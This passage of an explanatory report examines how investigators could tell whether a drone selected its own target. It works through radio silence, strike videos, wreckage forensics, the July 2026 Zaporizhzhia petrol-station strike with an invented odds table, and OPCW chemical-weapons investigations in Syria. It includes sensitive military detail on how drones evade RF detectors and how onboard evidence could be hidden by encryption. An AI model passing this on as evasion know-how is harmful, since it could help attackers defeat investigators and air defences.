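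He adds that the drones may instead be following GPS routes that someone programmed before launch. Russia regularly sends hundreds of Shaheds at Ukrainian cities in a single night, and most of them fly to stored coordinates. The number of drones alone is therefore weak evidence about who chose the targets. A large number makes hand-flying less likely, but that is only one of the three ways a person can choose a target.

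Adaptation is more useful because a drone on a preset route can't respond to its target's movements. If a lorry is travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, a drone flying to the position its crew entered ten minutes earlier will arrive 10 kilometres behind it. When a drone follows a moving vehicle round a corner and hits it, an investigator can practically rule out stored coordinates.

Pilots adapt too. Some operators around Kherson waited until a car had stopped and its passengers had opened the doors before dropping the explosive, which probably made the blast deadlier. An investigator also cannot assume that a long-range drone has no pilot. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, Russian forces use Shahed and Gerbera drones with cameras and radio control to chase moving targets behind the front.

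The three signs are more useful together, since a very fast reaction is evidence against a live pilot and a pursuit is evidence against a preset route. Neither rules out terminal guidance, because a drone that swerves after a lorry within a tenth of a second may be following a lorry that somebody marked a minute earlier. The strongest evidence an outsider could film is therefore a change of target, in which the drone dives at one lorry, loses it under a bridge, and turns to another that no person had marked. Even this could be a tracking error, because the software sometimes loses its object and jumps to a similar one nearby. The drone would then have hit something that nobody chose, but by mistake, and the crew would have a fair case that they had not used an autonomous weapon.

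### What radio silence means

A pilot who flies a drone by radio needs to send it commands and receive its video. First-person-view drones, small craft that pilots steer using the onboard camera, transmit video continuously, according to *Compact convolutional neural networks for AI-based drone detection system* (Farkas, Fazekas and colleagues, 2026). The one recorded for that paper sent analogue video at 5.8 gigahertz, near the frequencies of home Wi-Fi. A receiver close to the target should pick up the video easily but may miss the commands, which come from a transmitter many kilometres away.

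*Dim and Small Target Detection for Drone Broadcast Frames* (2025) notes that a malicious drone can turn off its video signal, leaving only the controller's commands to detect. A pilot without video can't steer the drone into a window, but the drone may still be able to receive an order to break off, so the absence of a signal from the drone doesn't prove that no one could intervene.

A receiver may also detect nothing because it missed the signal. The Hornet, an American-designed attack drone that Ukraine uses against Russian supply convoys, reportedly hides its control signal among civilian Wi-Fi traffic. The claim comes from a Russian military blogger cited in *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a France 24 investigation carried by Modern Ghana. Russian volunteers who took a Hornet apart reported that the Ukrainians had obtained Russian detectors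 and designed around their blind spots. Both sources are Russian and were explaining a Russian failure, but they had little reason to invent a radio link to a pilot. A convoy commander with one of those detectors would have picked up nothing and might have wrongly concluded that there was no pilot.

Detectors also make the opposite mistake, reporting a link that doesn't exist. In *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection* (2026), Upadhyay, Paudyal and colleagues tested three commercial drones indoors, with the equipment about two metres from the antennas. They trained a detector to distinguish a drone in contact with its controller from background signals. It recognised 59 of 60 live links and raised no false alarms in 20 background scans. When they switched the controllers on but left the drones off, the detector reported a linked drone in 30 of 60 scans.

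Once its training included controller-only scans and it could give no answer when unsure, the detector wrongly confirmed a link in only 5 percent of those scans, but it also confirmed only 40 percent of the real links. Near a front line, where many soldiers have controllers switched on, an investigator could easily mistake one crew's signal for proof that a pilot was flying somebody else's drone.

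The attack could also be over before the receiver has listened to every frequency. A full scan in that experiment took about 83 seconds and a shortened one 29, during which a drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour would cover about 2 kilometres and 700 metres respectively. Laboratory accuracy is a poor guide here as well. The first detector that Farkas and colleagues built, a small baseline model, scored over 99 percent in training but was unreliable on live signals. They had made its training examples from about 20 seconds of drone signal and a similar length of background.

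Suppose several good receivers covered all the likely frequencies for the whole flight and detected nothing from the weapon, and had picked up an ordinary piloted drone a few minutes earlier, which shows they were working. The weapon was then radio silent, which has at least three possible explanations: it chose its own target, it flew to preset coordinates, or a pilot controlled it through a cable.

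In a fibre-optic drone, video and commands travel through a thin glass thread that unwinds behind it. The onboard electronics still give off radio noise, but it is extremely weak and hard to detect, according to the U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones*. Distance used to be a partial check on whether a drone could be using a cable, because early cables were short. That check is now weak, as an analyst mentions cables of up to 50 kilometres in *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026), from RUSI, a London defence institute.

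In the invented sector from earlier, pilots flew 60 of every 100 drones to impact by radio, 20 drones used terminal guidance, 10 flew to coordinates and 10 picked their own targets. Suppose 10 of the 60 piloted drones used a cable instead of radio. Then 30 drones would fly without a radio link, and only 10 of those would pick their own targets, so a drone without a radio link would have a one in three chance of being autonomous. If it also chased a moving lorry, it could not be one of the 10 flying to coordinates, and the chance would rise to one in two.

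That assumes the receivers covered the whole flight. If they covered only the last kilometre, and crews set their terminal-guidance drones to stop transmitting after the lock, those 20 must be counted again, and the chance falls to one in four even with the chase. A receiver at the target can miss the moment of target selection, which may have come a minute earlier and several kilometres away.

According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's reporting, Ukrainian specialists relied partly on radio silence as evidence in Zaporizhzhia, where the drone that killed three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Three days before that strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, had warned residents that drone detectors would no longer protect them from the autonomous version of the Russian Molniya drone, DSnews.ua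 reported. His warning was sound whatever the reason for the silence, but an investigator needs to know the reason.

### Symbols on the attacker's screen

The most informative footage of drone attacks comes from the drones themselves. A drone that explodes on impact usually destroys any recording on board, so a video that runs up to the impact must have left the drone by radio or cable before the explosion, and somebody could have been watching it. The ten drones near Bakhmut, which by Kokhanovskyy's account had no link, sent back no video. Published videos therefore leave out the attacks in which a machine is most likely to have chosen its target alone, and even a thousand clips of piloted attacks can't show that the missing attacks are rare.

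Picture quality can reveal whether a drone used a radio or fibre-optic link. An analyst explains in RUSI's *Ukraine war* (2024) that radio video breaks up under interference while fibre-optic video stays clean, which is how experts recognised Russia's early cable drones. If the picture stays clean all the way down, the drone probably had a cable and therefore a pilot, although a strong radio link with no jamming nearby can look much the same.

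Symbols on the screen are harder to interpret. In many videos of the Hornet, a red square appears around a Russian truck and the drone dives at it. A recognition program may have found the truck unaided, a pilot may have marked it and started the tracking, or an editor may have drawn the square afterwards for effect. Unless an editor added it, the square proves that software was following the truck, but not whether the program or the pilot chose it.

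On-screen squares around several vehicles at once, each with a label and a score, suggest that a recognition program is running, while a square that appears where a cursor has just stopped suggests that a person placed it. Even a screen full of labels doesn't prove that the weapon chose its own target, because the system may propose targets and wait for a pilot to press a button, and the video may not show the button press.

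People who follow the Hornet closely haven't settled whether it selects its own targets. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told France 24 that the drone can select a target with no connection to its pilot, but that the exact role of AI remains unclear. The manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, declined to comment, and the Ukrainian army did not answer. In its captions, the Azov Brigade credits "pilots". France 24 located 13 strike videos and found that nine of the strikes took place more than 80 kilometres from the front. That is beyond the reach of any drone's fibre-optic cable on record, so the drones presumably sent the video back by radio, and a person may have had the chance to choose the target.

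Whoever publishes a clip decides where it starts and ends. The Kherson channels set their videos to music and styled them like video games. One of Pavlenko's videos ends a few seconds after the munition lands. The footage before the square appears is the most useful for judging control, but an editor who wants an exciting clip will cut it first. OHCHR advises investigators to capture the whole file and to give an incomplete one less weight.

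Its 2020 cover used an AI-generated satellite image because fabrication was already a concern. Programs that generate video have improved greatly since then, and it is no longer hard to make a convincing fake of a drone's view as it dives at a truck, including the red square. Some newer cameras and phones sign each file as they record it, so anyone can check whether it has changed. But this is little help if a military drone's camera doesn't sign its files, or if a platform strips out the signature on upload.

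The better defence against faked footage is the slow work that Human Rights Watch did in Kherson. *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* argues that such investigations depend more on method than on tools. A generated clip has to match a real street, the shadows for that hour, the damage in later photographs and a person with the right wounds. A forger can't easily supply the last two. A real video with a false symbol added passes all these tests, because the street, the hour, the drone and the victim are real. To catch that, an investigator would need the original recording from the operator's screen or the drone's flight log. Human Rights Watch has asked all governments to keep such logs and give investigators access to them.

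## What wreckage can show, and the Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026

A drone that comes down without exploding may still carry its flight log and the computer that steered it. Armies lose huge numbers of drones in mass launches, and Kallenborn sees this as an opportunity for arms control because the other side can collect the wrecks and take them apart. If one drone in ten failed to detonate, to use an invented figure, a group of six would leave at least one dud 47 percent of the time, and five such groups would leave at least one 96 percent of the time. But an examiner investigating a death would have to draw conclusions about the drone that exploded from a different drone that did not.

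### Taking a drone apart

The basic routine comes from police work on consumer drones. *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Forensic Investigation Process* (Roder, Choo and Le-Khac, 2018) sets out twenty steps and tests them on a DJI Phantom 3, a popular quadcopter. Six of the steps come before anyone looks for data. The examiner notes who seized the drone, when and where, and whether it arrived in a sealed, numbered bag. The drone is kept in a shielded box so that nobody can wipe or alter its memory by radio. The examiner photographs it from every side with a clock in the picture, identifies the model, and looks up where that model stores its data. After a strike on a city, people rarely work in that order. Rescuers and bomb disposal teams reach the wreck first, followed by soldiers who want to know how to stop the next attack.

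To find out who chose the target, an examiner first looks for parts that could have carried a command to the drone, such as a control receiver with its antenna, a mobile-phone modem with a SIM card, or a spool for a fibre-optic cable. A satellite-navigation antenna doesn't count, because it only picks up position signals. A crash can tear antennas off, so the examiner also checks for an empty socket, a cut wire, or a bare patch on a circuit board where a receiver was mounted.

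If the drone had no means of receiving commands, nobody could have steered it or called it off after launch. Most hardware findings show only what a weapon could do, but this one also shows that nobody piloted the drone on that flight, whatever its settings. Kallenborn calls it strong evidence that the drone operated autonomously. That is true of its flight but not necessarily of its target selection, because a drone flying to stored coordinates doesn't need a receiver either, and in that case a person chose the target before launch.

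Nearly every drone has a flight controller, a small board that reads the motion sensors and keeps the craft steady. A drone that analyses its own camera images usually carries a second, more powerful computer. In *Who Watches the New Watchmen?*, a review of drone forensics, Mantas and Patsakis (2021) call this the companion computer and note that it runs its own operating system and can store a record of the scripts it ran. The simplest hand-flown drones have so few electronics that they leave practically no digital evidence.

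A companion computer shows that the drone could have run recognition software. Kallenborn does not treat a chip designed for AI as conclusive, but he thinks the absence of one is strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities. That holds for small drones that find targets by camera, but not for a radar-hunting weapon like the Harpy, which can work with modest electronics.

A drone's data may be on a removable card, in memory soldered to a board, on the companion computer's own drive, or not on the drone at all. According to Roder and colleagues, the DJI Phantom 4 has two memory cards, one for pictures and one for a flight log detailed enough to include motor speeds, while the Yuneec Typhoon H, another commercial drone, stores its flight log on the ground controller. If a military drone works like the Yuneec, the log of an attack is with the ground controller on the other side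 of the front.

Stored maps, the pictures of the ground that some drones navigate by, are among the more useful files because the area they cover can help show whether the drone was searching for a target. A narrow strip of pictures ending at one address suggests that the crew had one destination in mind, while pictures of a whole district leave open the possibility of a search. The presence of maps alone reveals little about who chose the target, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates may need them as much as one that searches.

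Recognition software has several parts that an examiner has to read separately: the trained network, the list of labels, and the control program that acts on the scores. The labels show which kinds of object the developers cared about, but not whether a detection changes the drone's course. The same network could offer choices to a pilot, pick a target by itself, or correct the drone's aim at an object whose position the crew had already entered. To tell these uses apart, the examiner has to follow the control program from the score to the steering command and check what conditions it sets. For example, the program might ignore anything it recognises beyond a certain distance from the stored coordinates.

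The flight log is the part of a wreck most likely to show whether the weapon selected its own target in that strike. According to Mantas and Patsakis, a commercial drone's log holds its position and altitude throughout the flight, battery and signal statistics, and error messages. They add that the flight controller may also hold the planned mission, sometimes with earlier missions that the operator never cleared. Their review describes DROP, a tool Clark and colleagues built to extract the Phantom 3's logs from a file that DJI had encrypted and stored in its own format. Mantas and Patsakis had earlier written a tool for drones of any make that run ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot.

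An investigator with a log of that kind from an attack drone could reconstruct its route and compare it with the planned one. A signal strength of zero from launch to impact would rule out a pilot steering by radio. If the drone suddenly left the planned route a second after its software recognised something, that would be close to proof that it had selected its own target. But makers of commercial drones include these logs so that owners can trace faults, and engineers have less reason to include one in a drone built to explode, because it never comes back to them.

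### What defeats the work

The warhead is usually close to the memory, so an explosion that works as planned destroys the evidence, and a fire afterwards may destroy what is left. Military drones may also have a self-destruct function meant to prevent laboratory analysis.

Encryption is a worse obstacle in the long run because it also protects the data on drones that fail to explode. Clark and colleagues got past the protection on DJI's files, but they could buy as many Phantoms as they wanted, fly them, and compare each flight with the file it produced. Examiners of a military drone seldom have a working copy and never have the manual. Kallenborn notes that reference copies of the memory, with known components and software, exist for many commercial drones but not for military ones. An examiner may therefore extract every byte intact and still not know whether a column of numbers records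 the strength of a radio link or the confidence of the recognition software.

The examination can also damage the evidence. Examiners generally have to switch a drone on to read its built-in memory, and Roder and colleagues warn that data may change without the examiner noticing, so two examinations are unlikely to give the same result. Many of the tools for reading logs come from hobbyists, and no one has validated them to the standard a court would want. A government accused of using an autonomous weapon would raise both objections, and would add that its enemy held the files for weeks and had the equipment to alter the memory as well as read it.

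### What had turned up before the strike

In the week before the Zaporizhzhia strike, Ukrainian specialists were already finding Russian drones with an onboard computer and no control link. On 1 July 2026 the Ukrainian radio specialist Beskrestnov announced that a Molniya, a small fixed-wing attack drone that Russia mass-produces, had attacked a Ukrainian site without any control antenna. The drone carried only a camera and a computer, InternetUA reported. Beskrestnov had seen the same arrangement on another Russian drone, the V2U, and had written several times that Russia was using the V2U to train a neural network.

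Beskrestnov was careful that day to say only that things were heading towards a point where navigation, the search for a target and the attack would all be fully autonomous. He could infer from the missing antenna how the drone had flown, but not what its computer did on arrival, and he seems to have regarded autonomous targeting as still to come. Two days later he called the same kind of Molniya "autonomous", with AI, and said that Russia had begun to use it on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia.

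Life.ru, a Russian outlet that receives state funding, repeated his finding within hours as proof of the Russian defence industry's success. It had no information of its own, so its report was not a Russian confirmation. The report does show that, five days before three civilians died, a pro-government outlet saw no need to deny the claim.

The modified Shahed differs in having a link to an operator. Russia calls its version of the Shahed the Geran, and according to BlackSeaNews, Beskrestnov described a variant, the "Geran Seeker", that recognises targets and locks on to them automatically. It can therefore finish an attack if it loses contact with its operator. An examiner who looked no further than the antenna would conclude that a person was in charge. But the link may have dropped before the operator marked a target, in which case the software chose one, or afterwards, in which case the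 software only followed the operator's choice. The wreckage would be the same either way, and only a log with the times of the last contact and the lock would show which had happened.

Ukrainian units had also shot down AI-equipped Molniyas over the Zaporizhzhia sector in late June. sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) reports that Russia usually launched up to ten at a time there, at various times of day, and that they were hard to detect. Preliminary information suggested a single operator, Russia's 50th Separate Unmanned Systems Brigade. If that is right, evidence from one drone is more likely to apply to another, because drones tested by one brigade in one sector probably carry similar software. The article describes the drones as having "elements" of artificial intelligence, and the soldiers it cites said that they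 fly autonomously. Autonomous flight goes further than terminal guidance after a pilot has marked a target, but the description would also fit a drone flying to preset coordinates.

### The strike of 6 July

On the morning of 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked petrol stations in the Zaporizhzhia and Kharkiv regions, near the front, DSnews.ua reported. The Zaporizhzhia regional governor said that day that a drone had hit the grounds of a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and damaged cars there. The emergency service initially reported two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy. Five of the injured were in hospital that evening, according to Glavnoe. The death toll later rose to three. The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

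Nobody in these first reports mentioned artificial intelligence. The strike was one of many on the city, which Russia had attacked with jet-powered drones on 2 July, with guided bombs and drones on 3 July, and again on 4 July, according to RBC-Ukraine. The claim about autonomy became widely known seven weeks later, in late August, when Kramer reported it in the New York Times.

In the later account, people launched the drone towards the petrol station, and its software, trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks, then picked the exact point to hit. But before reaching the station, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall, and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The governor's statement on the day placed the hit on the station's grounds. The two accounts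 may refer to places within the same few dozen metres, or the governor may have spoken before anyone had worked out the drone's path.

The miss makes the case harder to judge. When a drone hits a propane tank, the tank is some evidence of the drone's intended target. Here the impact was on a wall that made no sense as a target for a person or a program, so everything known about the intended target comes from inside the drones.

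Meduza's summary lists what persuaded the Ukrainian specialists. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Russia launched the drones at the city in waves. They contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots and machine vision that costs a few hundred dollars. Its memory was not encrypted, so the specialists could look at the terrain images that the drone used to stay on course. They also examined code which, they said, showed the kinds of target that the drone's makers had trained it to recognise and attack.

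Ukrainian air-defence officers and the specialists who worked on the wrecks drew the same conclusion from this. "Machines are making decisions to strike," said Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences.

Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told Kramer that the strike was the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting had killed civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) makes the broader claim that these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, while Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* says only that it could be the first reported instance. According to the rest of the account, a crew chose the petrol station, so Bondar's "fully autonomous" describes only the last stage of the flight, when no person could see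 or stop anything.

Russia had not publicly acknowledged the strike when Gizmodo wrote about it in August. Its silence is weak evidence, since Russia seldom comments on particular drone strikes that kill civilians, but it means there is no Russian account to compare with the wreckage.

### Who examined what

Ukraine held all the physical evidence. Drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators working with the Ukrainian authorities examined the remains of the fatal drone and of other Molniyas that had struck the city. Some of the drones in the attack had exploded, and others had come down largely intact.

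The reporters saw less. Officials showed them two drones that had failed to detonate, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module inside each. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii does not appear in the New York Times article.

That gap matters for the most important piece of evidence, because the published accounts differ on which drone the readable computer came from. Gizmodo writes that officials recovered it from the debris of the drone responsible. The Insider reports that Ukrainian experts found the modules in the wreckage of other Russian drones. Tom's Hardware mentions modules from this attack and from intact test drones, and "this attack" could mean any of the half-dozen aircraft. A computer next to an exploding warhead may well not have survived in a readable state. If it did not, the terrain images and the code came from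 another drone in the group or from one that landed on another day.

Nvidia is the only party outside Ukraine known to have confirmed any technical detail. After the newspaper sent it photographs, the company agreed that they showed its Jetson Orin. It said that it does not sell the modules in Russia, that resellers offer them widely, and that it can't track each one after the sale. According to Gizmodo, the circuit board that carried the chip was stamped "Made in China". Nvidia's answer establishes what the part was, but not which drone it came from or what software was on it.

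Some organisations specialise in tracing weapon parts. Kallenborn names Conflict Armament Research, a Britain-based group that documents captured weapons in the field and uses serial numbers and date codes to trace their components back through manufacturers and dealers. According to The Insider, Ukraine's military intelligence service reported on 12 August that a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, contained a Jetson Orin with markings showing it was made in March 2025. Russia therefore obtained the part after Western governments had imposed sweeping export restrictions.

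Tracing has a narrower use in establishing who chose a target. The same module is used in a cruise missile and in a small propeller drone, and a missile might need it only to navigate, so its presence does not prove that a weapon selected its own target. Serial numbers could, however, link the drones of 6 July to each other. If a fragment of the fatal drone's module carried a number from the same batch as the modules in the two intact drones, it would be more plausible that all three left the same workshop with the same software.

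### Working the odds

The numbers in this calculation are invented, and serve only to show how much each finding can change the odds. Suppose there are 1,000 drone strikes in a sector where Russia is testing new models. Pilots fly 600 of the drones to impact by radio. In another 200 strikes, a pilot marks the target by radio and terminal guidance steers the drone to it. Crews send 150 drones to preset coordinates. In the remaining 50 strikes, the machine selects the target. Before any evidence, the odds of machine selection are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19.

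The receivers around the city detect no signal from the drone. This always happens with the last two kinds of drone. It sometimes happens with the others too, because a receiver can be in the wrong place or tuned to the wrong band. Beskrestnov had warned earlier that Russia was flying this model, the Molniya, on frequencies that most detectors don't cover, according to BlackSeaNews. If the receivers miss 30 of the 600 piloted drones and 20 of the 200 with terminal guidance, they detect no signal from 250 drones in total, 50 of which chose their own targets.

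The examiners then find no antenna on the wreck. The antenna may have burned or broken off without a trace on 2 percent of the drones that had one, which leaves one of the 50 radio-controlled drones that the receivers missed.

| Evidence so far | Piloted by radio | Marked by a pilot, then terminal guidance | Preset coordinates | Machine picks the object | Chance that the machine picked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
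| None | 600 | 200 | 150 | 50 | 5% |
| No radio signal detected | 30 | 20 | 150 | 50 | 20% |
| No antenna on the wreck | less than 1 | less than 1 | 150 | 50 | 25% |
| Computer able to recognise objects | less than 1 | less than 1 | 60 | 50 | 45% |
| Stored terrain images | less than 1 | less than 1 | 60 | 50 | 45% |
| Code to recognise and attack propane tanks | 0 | 0 | 6 | 50 | 89% |

Radio silence raises the chance from 5 to 20 percent, and the missing antenna raises it only to 25. Multiplying the starting odds by the likelihood ratio of each finding taken alone, 4.75 for the silence and about 5.7 for the antenna, would wrongly give 59 percent. A drone without an antenna can't transmit, so the two findings are nearly the same fact, observed separately by two groups of people. The second observation still guards against a mistake in the first. If the receivers were listening on the wrong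 frequencies, the missing antenna would still show that the drone could not transmit.

The calculation also assumes that none of the drones had a fibre-optic cable. A drone piloted through such a cable would pass both tests, but examiners with an intact drone would be very unlikely to miss the spool.

Even conclusive evidence that there was no radio link can't raise the chance above 25 percent in this example, because the 150 drones on preset coordinates have no link either. A petrol station is easy to hit by coordinates because it doesn't move and its position is on any map. Russia was attacking so many petrol stations that summer that Beskrestnov spoke of a campaign to burn them out, and most of the drones it used presumably needed only coordinates.

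If 60 of the 150 coordinate drones carry a computer to navigate by pictures of the ground, finding a computer in the wreckage helps somewhat to identify a drone that picks its own object. Finding terrain images as well adds nothing, because all 60 of those drones have them and, in this example, so do all 50 drones that pick their own object.

The recognition code is the only item on the Ukrainian list that bears on who chose the object. A drone that flies to a stored position doesn't need code for recognizing a propane tank. Some might carry the code anyway, because the factory loads the same software on every drone and crews switch parts of it off, or the examiners might misread what they found. The table allows for this in 6 cases out of 60, which gives the code a likelihood ratio of 10 and brings the chance to 89 percent.

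That figure assumes that the code came from the drone that exploded. If there is a one in five chance that it came from another drone and is no evidence about this one, the result falls to about 80 percent, because in those cases the probability is only the 45 percent in the row above. The assumed mix of drones matters even more. With only 10 self-selecting drones in the 1,000, and 190 on coordinates, the full list of evidence would give 57 percent, or 48 percent after the same allowance for the code's origin. The Ukrainian findings are good evidence under either mix, but they support "probably" under the first and leave the question about even under the second. Knowing how many drones of each kind Russia was launching at Zaporizhzhia in July would narrow this a good deal, and Ukraine's air-defence staff may well have those numbers.

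The strike also shows that "the machine picks the object", which the table treats as a simple category, can cover different divisions of choice between crew and software. If the control program let the drone attack a propane tank only within 50 metres of the coordinates the crew had entered, the crew chose a handful of tanks at one address and the software chose among them. If the limit was 5 kilometres, the crew chose a type of object and a part of the city. The recognition code would contain the same labels in both cases. Only one number in the mission settings would differ, and neither Meduza nor The Insider reports what it was.

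The code shows what the drone could do, and its launch without a link shows fairly well what the crew had set it to do. But they don't show whether the software had recognised a tank before the drone hit the wall. The drone may have recognised one, turned towards it, and run into a building that its steering took no account of. Or it may still have been following its stored route, a little low or to one side, when it hit the building. In that case it had not yet chosen a target, and the three people died because it navigated badly and no operator could pull it up. Neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions a flight log or a saved camera frame, and without one of these the wreckage can't show which happened.

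### What independent examiners would need

An outside team would first have to establish which pieces came from the fatal drone. The team would need photographs of the fragments where they lay under the damaged wall, a record of who picked them up, and a way to match them to the items in the laboratory, such as a serial number or a broken edge that fits. The city was hit on four of the five days from 2 to 6 July, so wreckage from different attacks could easily end up in one storeroom.

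Next the team would need complete copies of the memory from every module that Ukraine recovered, made, if still possible, before anyone started the drones up again. Screenshots of the code would not be enough, because the label list, the network, the control program and the mission settings are separate files, and the argument depends on how they work together. Copies from several drones would also help expose tampering, since a forger would have to change all of them consistently, including the file dates.

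Engineers can experiment on the intact drones, which they can't do with film or fragments. With the warhead out, they can connect the drone's computer to a test rig, feed it simulated camera pictures and positions for the approach to the petrol station, and record its steering commands. They can then move the simulated propane tank across the road and repeat the flight. If the drone follows the tank, the software is choosing it. If the drone flies to the old spot and hits the ground there, it was flying to coordinates and the recognition code made no difference. Further runs could remove the tank, add a bus, or put a second tank 300 metres off. The software may not respond to simulated pictures as it would to a real street, so a failure to react would prove less than a reaction. Even so, engineers would learn more about the setting from a few days of these tests than from all the photographs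 so far.

The team would also want the air-defence recordings from that morning, with the receivers' positions and the frequencies they covered, to check whether a group of about six drones was silent on every band.

Ukraine has a military reason to refuse much of this. Beskrestnov said in early July that the armed forces would work out countermeasures without publicity, DSnews.ua reported. An experiment that shows what the drone targets also shows how to distract it, and Russia could correct that weakness if the results became public. A neutral laboratory that took sealed samples, as happens with suspected chemical weapons, would avoid part of this problem, but no such laboratory currently has a mandate to accept drones.

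Later inquiries are also likely to be harder. The Ukrainian specialists could read the code because whoever assembled the drones had left the modules unencrypted. Jetson modules can encrypt their storage without new hardware, and since August anyone building these drones in Russia has been able to read in the press how much the unencrypted files revealed.

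## How investigators prove that a chemical weapon was used

Chemical weapons inspectors have neutral laboratories and agreed rules for handling evidence, both of which the Zaporizhzhia investigation lacked. Some of their hardest cases were in Syria, where the accused government denied everything and often controlled the site. Most inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty has been in force since 29 April 1997 and bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons.

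### What the treaty lets inspectors do

The OPCW assesses what member states declare, inspects the declared sites, carries out challenge inspections on request, and investigates alleged use, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a handbook for a student conference.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare any chemical weapons they hold, the plants that made them, and civilian factories that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors then visit to check the declarations. According to the American Chemical Society, which describes these visits as cooperative, inspectors made more than 5,500 of them in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014.

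Routine inspections are poor at finding what a government left out of its declaration. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, declared a stockpile and gave it up for destruction. The government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's is now working with inspectors to destroy weapons that his government never declared, the Syrian state news agency reports in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026). Inspectors had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs by September, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In October the new government handed over about 100,000 documents on the old programme, according to *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026).

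Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, including undeclared sites, and the accused government may not refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No government requested one in the treaty's first 24 years, and there is no public record of a request since. The United States accused Iran of violations for years without requesting one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one after the Douma attack of April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes. Governments probably hold back because an inspection that finds nothing would clear the accused, and because the accused could demand one in return.

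By 2021 no member had formally invoked the treaty's own procedure for alleged use either. The investigations in Syria ran under separate mandates.

### Ghouta, August 2013

Early on 21 August 2013, rockets hit Ghouta, a belt of opposition-held suburbs around Damascus. A United Nations team led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström had arrived in the city three days earlier to investigate earlier allegations of chemical attacks. Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the team worked under an investigative power that the General Assembly had given the Secretary-General in 1987.

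The team had little time (United Nations, 2013). The government and opposition groups agreed to stop fighting for five hours a day from 26 to 29 August. The inspectors spent two hours in one suburb and five and a half in two others, and a sniper attacked their convoy on the first day. Before the visits, they had asked opposition contacts to find a local doctor to gather survivors with severe symptoms. Local doctors presented 80 people, and the team's doctors examined 36. Choosing the sickest people is a sensible way to find out whether anyone was exposed to a poison, but it can't show how many were.

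The inspectors collected 30 samples from the ground, buildings and rocket remains, and supervised local staff who drew blood from 34 survivors. They had sealed their sampling wipes in clean vials beforehand and filmed themselves doing it. At least one inspector stayed with the samples until the team had sealed them. Syrian representatives watched the handover to the OPCW's laboratory staff at Rotterdam airport on 31 August. The laboratory checked and broke the seals, divided the samples, resealed the portions and sent them to separate OPCW-approved laboratories.

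One laboratory found signs of sarin, a nerve agent, in 31 of the 34 blood samples. Another found them in 29, disagreeing with the first on only two. Splitting each sample between two laboratories is a strong protection against laboratory error. If, hypothetically, each laboratory wrongly reported sarin in one of every 50 clean samples, and their errors were independent, both would wrongly report it in the same clean sample only once in 2,500. But splitting doesn't help if somebody contaminated the sample before the inspectors collected it. The blood was hard to fake in that way, because the survivors also had symptoms of nerve agent poisoning, and some still had constricted pupils days later.

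Inspectors linked the poison to a weapon through the remains of rockets. They measured and photographed the remains, and most of the rockets or fragments they sampled contained sarin. The larger type of rocket had a warhead that could hold about 56 litres of liquid. At one site the team traced a rocket's path back from its crater to a damaged corner of the building next door. The team reported that people had clearly moved fragments before it arrived.

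The team found "clear and convincing evidence" that rockets had delivered sarin. It did not name the attacker, because its mandate covered only whether someone had used chemical weapons. According to The Moscow Times (2013), Human Rights Watch said the team's trajectory measurements suggested that the rockets came from a Syrian Republican Guard base, while Russia's ambassador told the Security Council that he questioned some of the findings.

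The same team was stricter about Khan al-Asal, where soldiers and civilians had fallen ill on 19 March 2013. In its final report, reprinted in part in EA WorldView's *The Conclusions of the Final Report of the UN Mission*, the team called the information about a chemical attack credible. But it wrote that it could not independently verify the release, because it had no samples collected under chain of custody and no first-hand information about the weapon. The Secretary-General explained that the team had to control or independently check the custody of every sample, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission, which oversaw the removal of Syria's declared stockpile.

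### Douma, April 2018

Sarin has no peaceful use, so finding it in a survivor's blood almost proves that someone used a chemical weapon. Chlorine is harder, because waterworks and factories use it everywhere and the Convention does not ban having it. The treaty defines a chemical weapon largely by purpose, so any toxic chemical counts unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and amounts that fit that purpose. Even a lawfully made substance becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses it to cause harm, as the OPCW (2020) explains in its first report on who carried out attacks in Syria. For example, a legal cylinder of chlorine from a swimming pool becomes a chemical weapon if someone drops it on a house. Possession therefore proves little, and investigators have to prove use.

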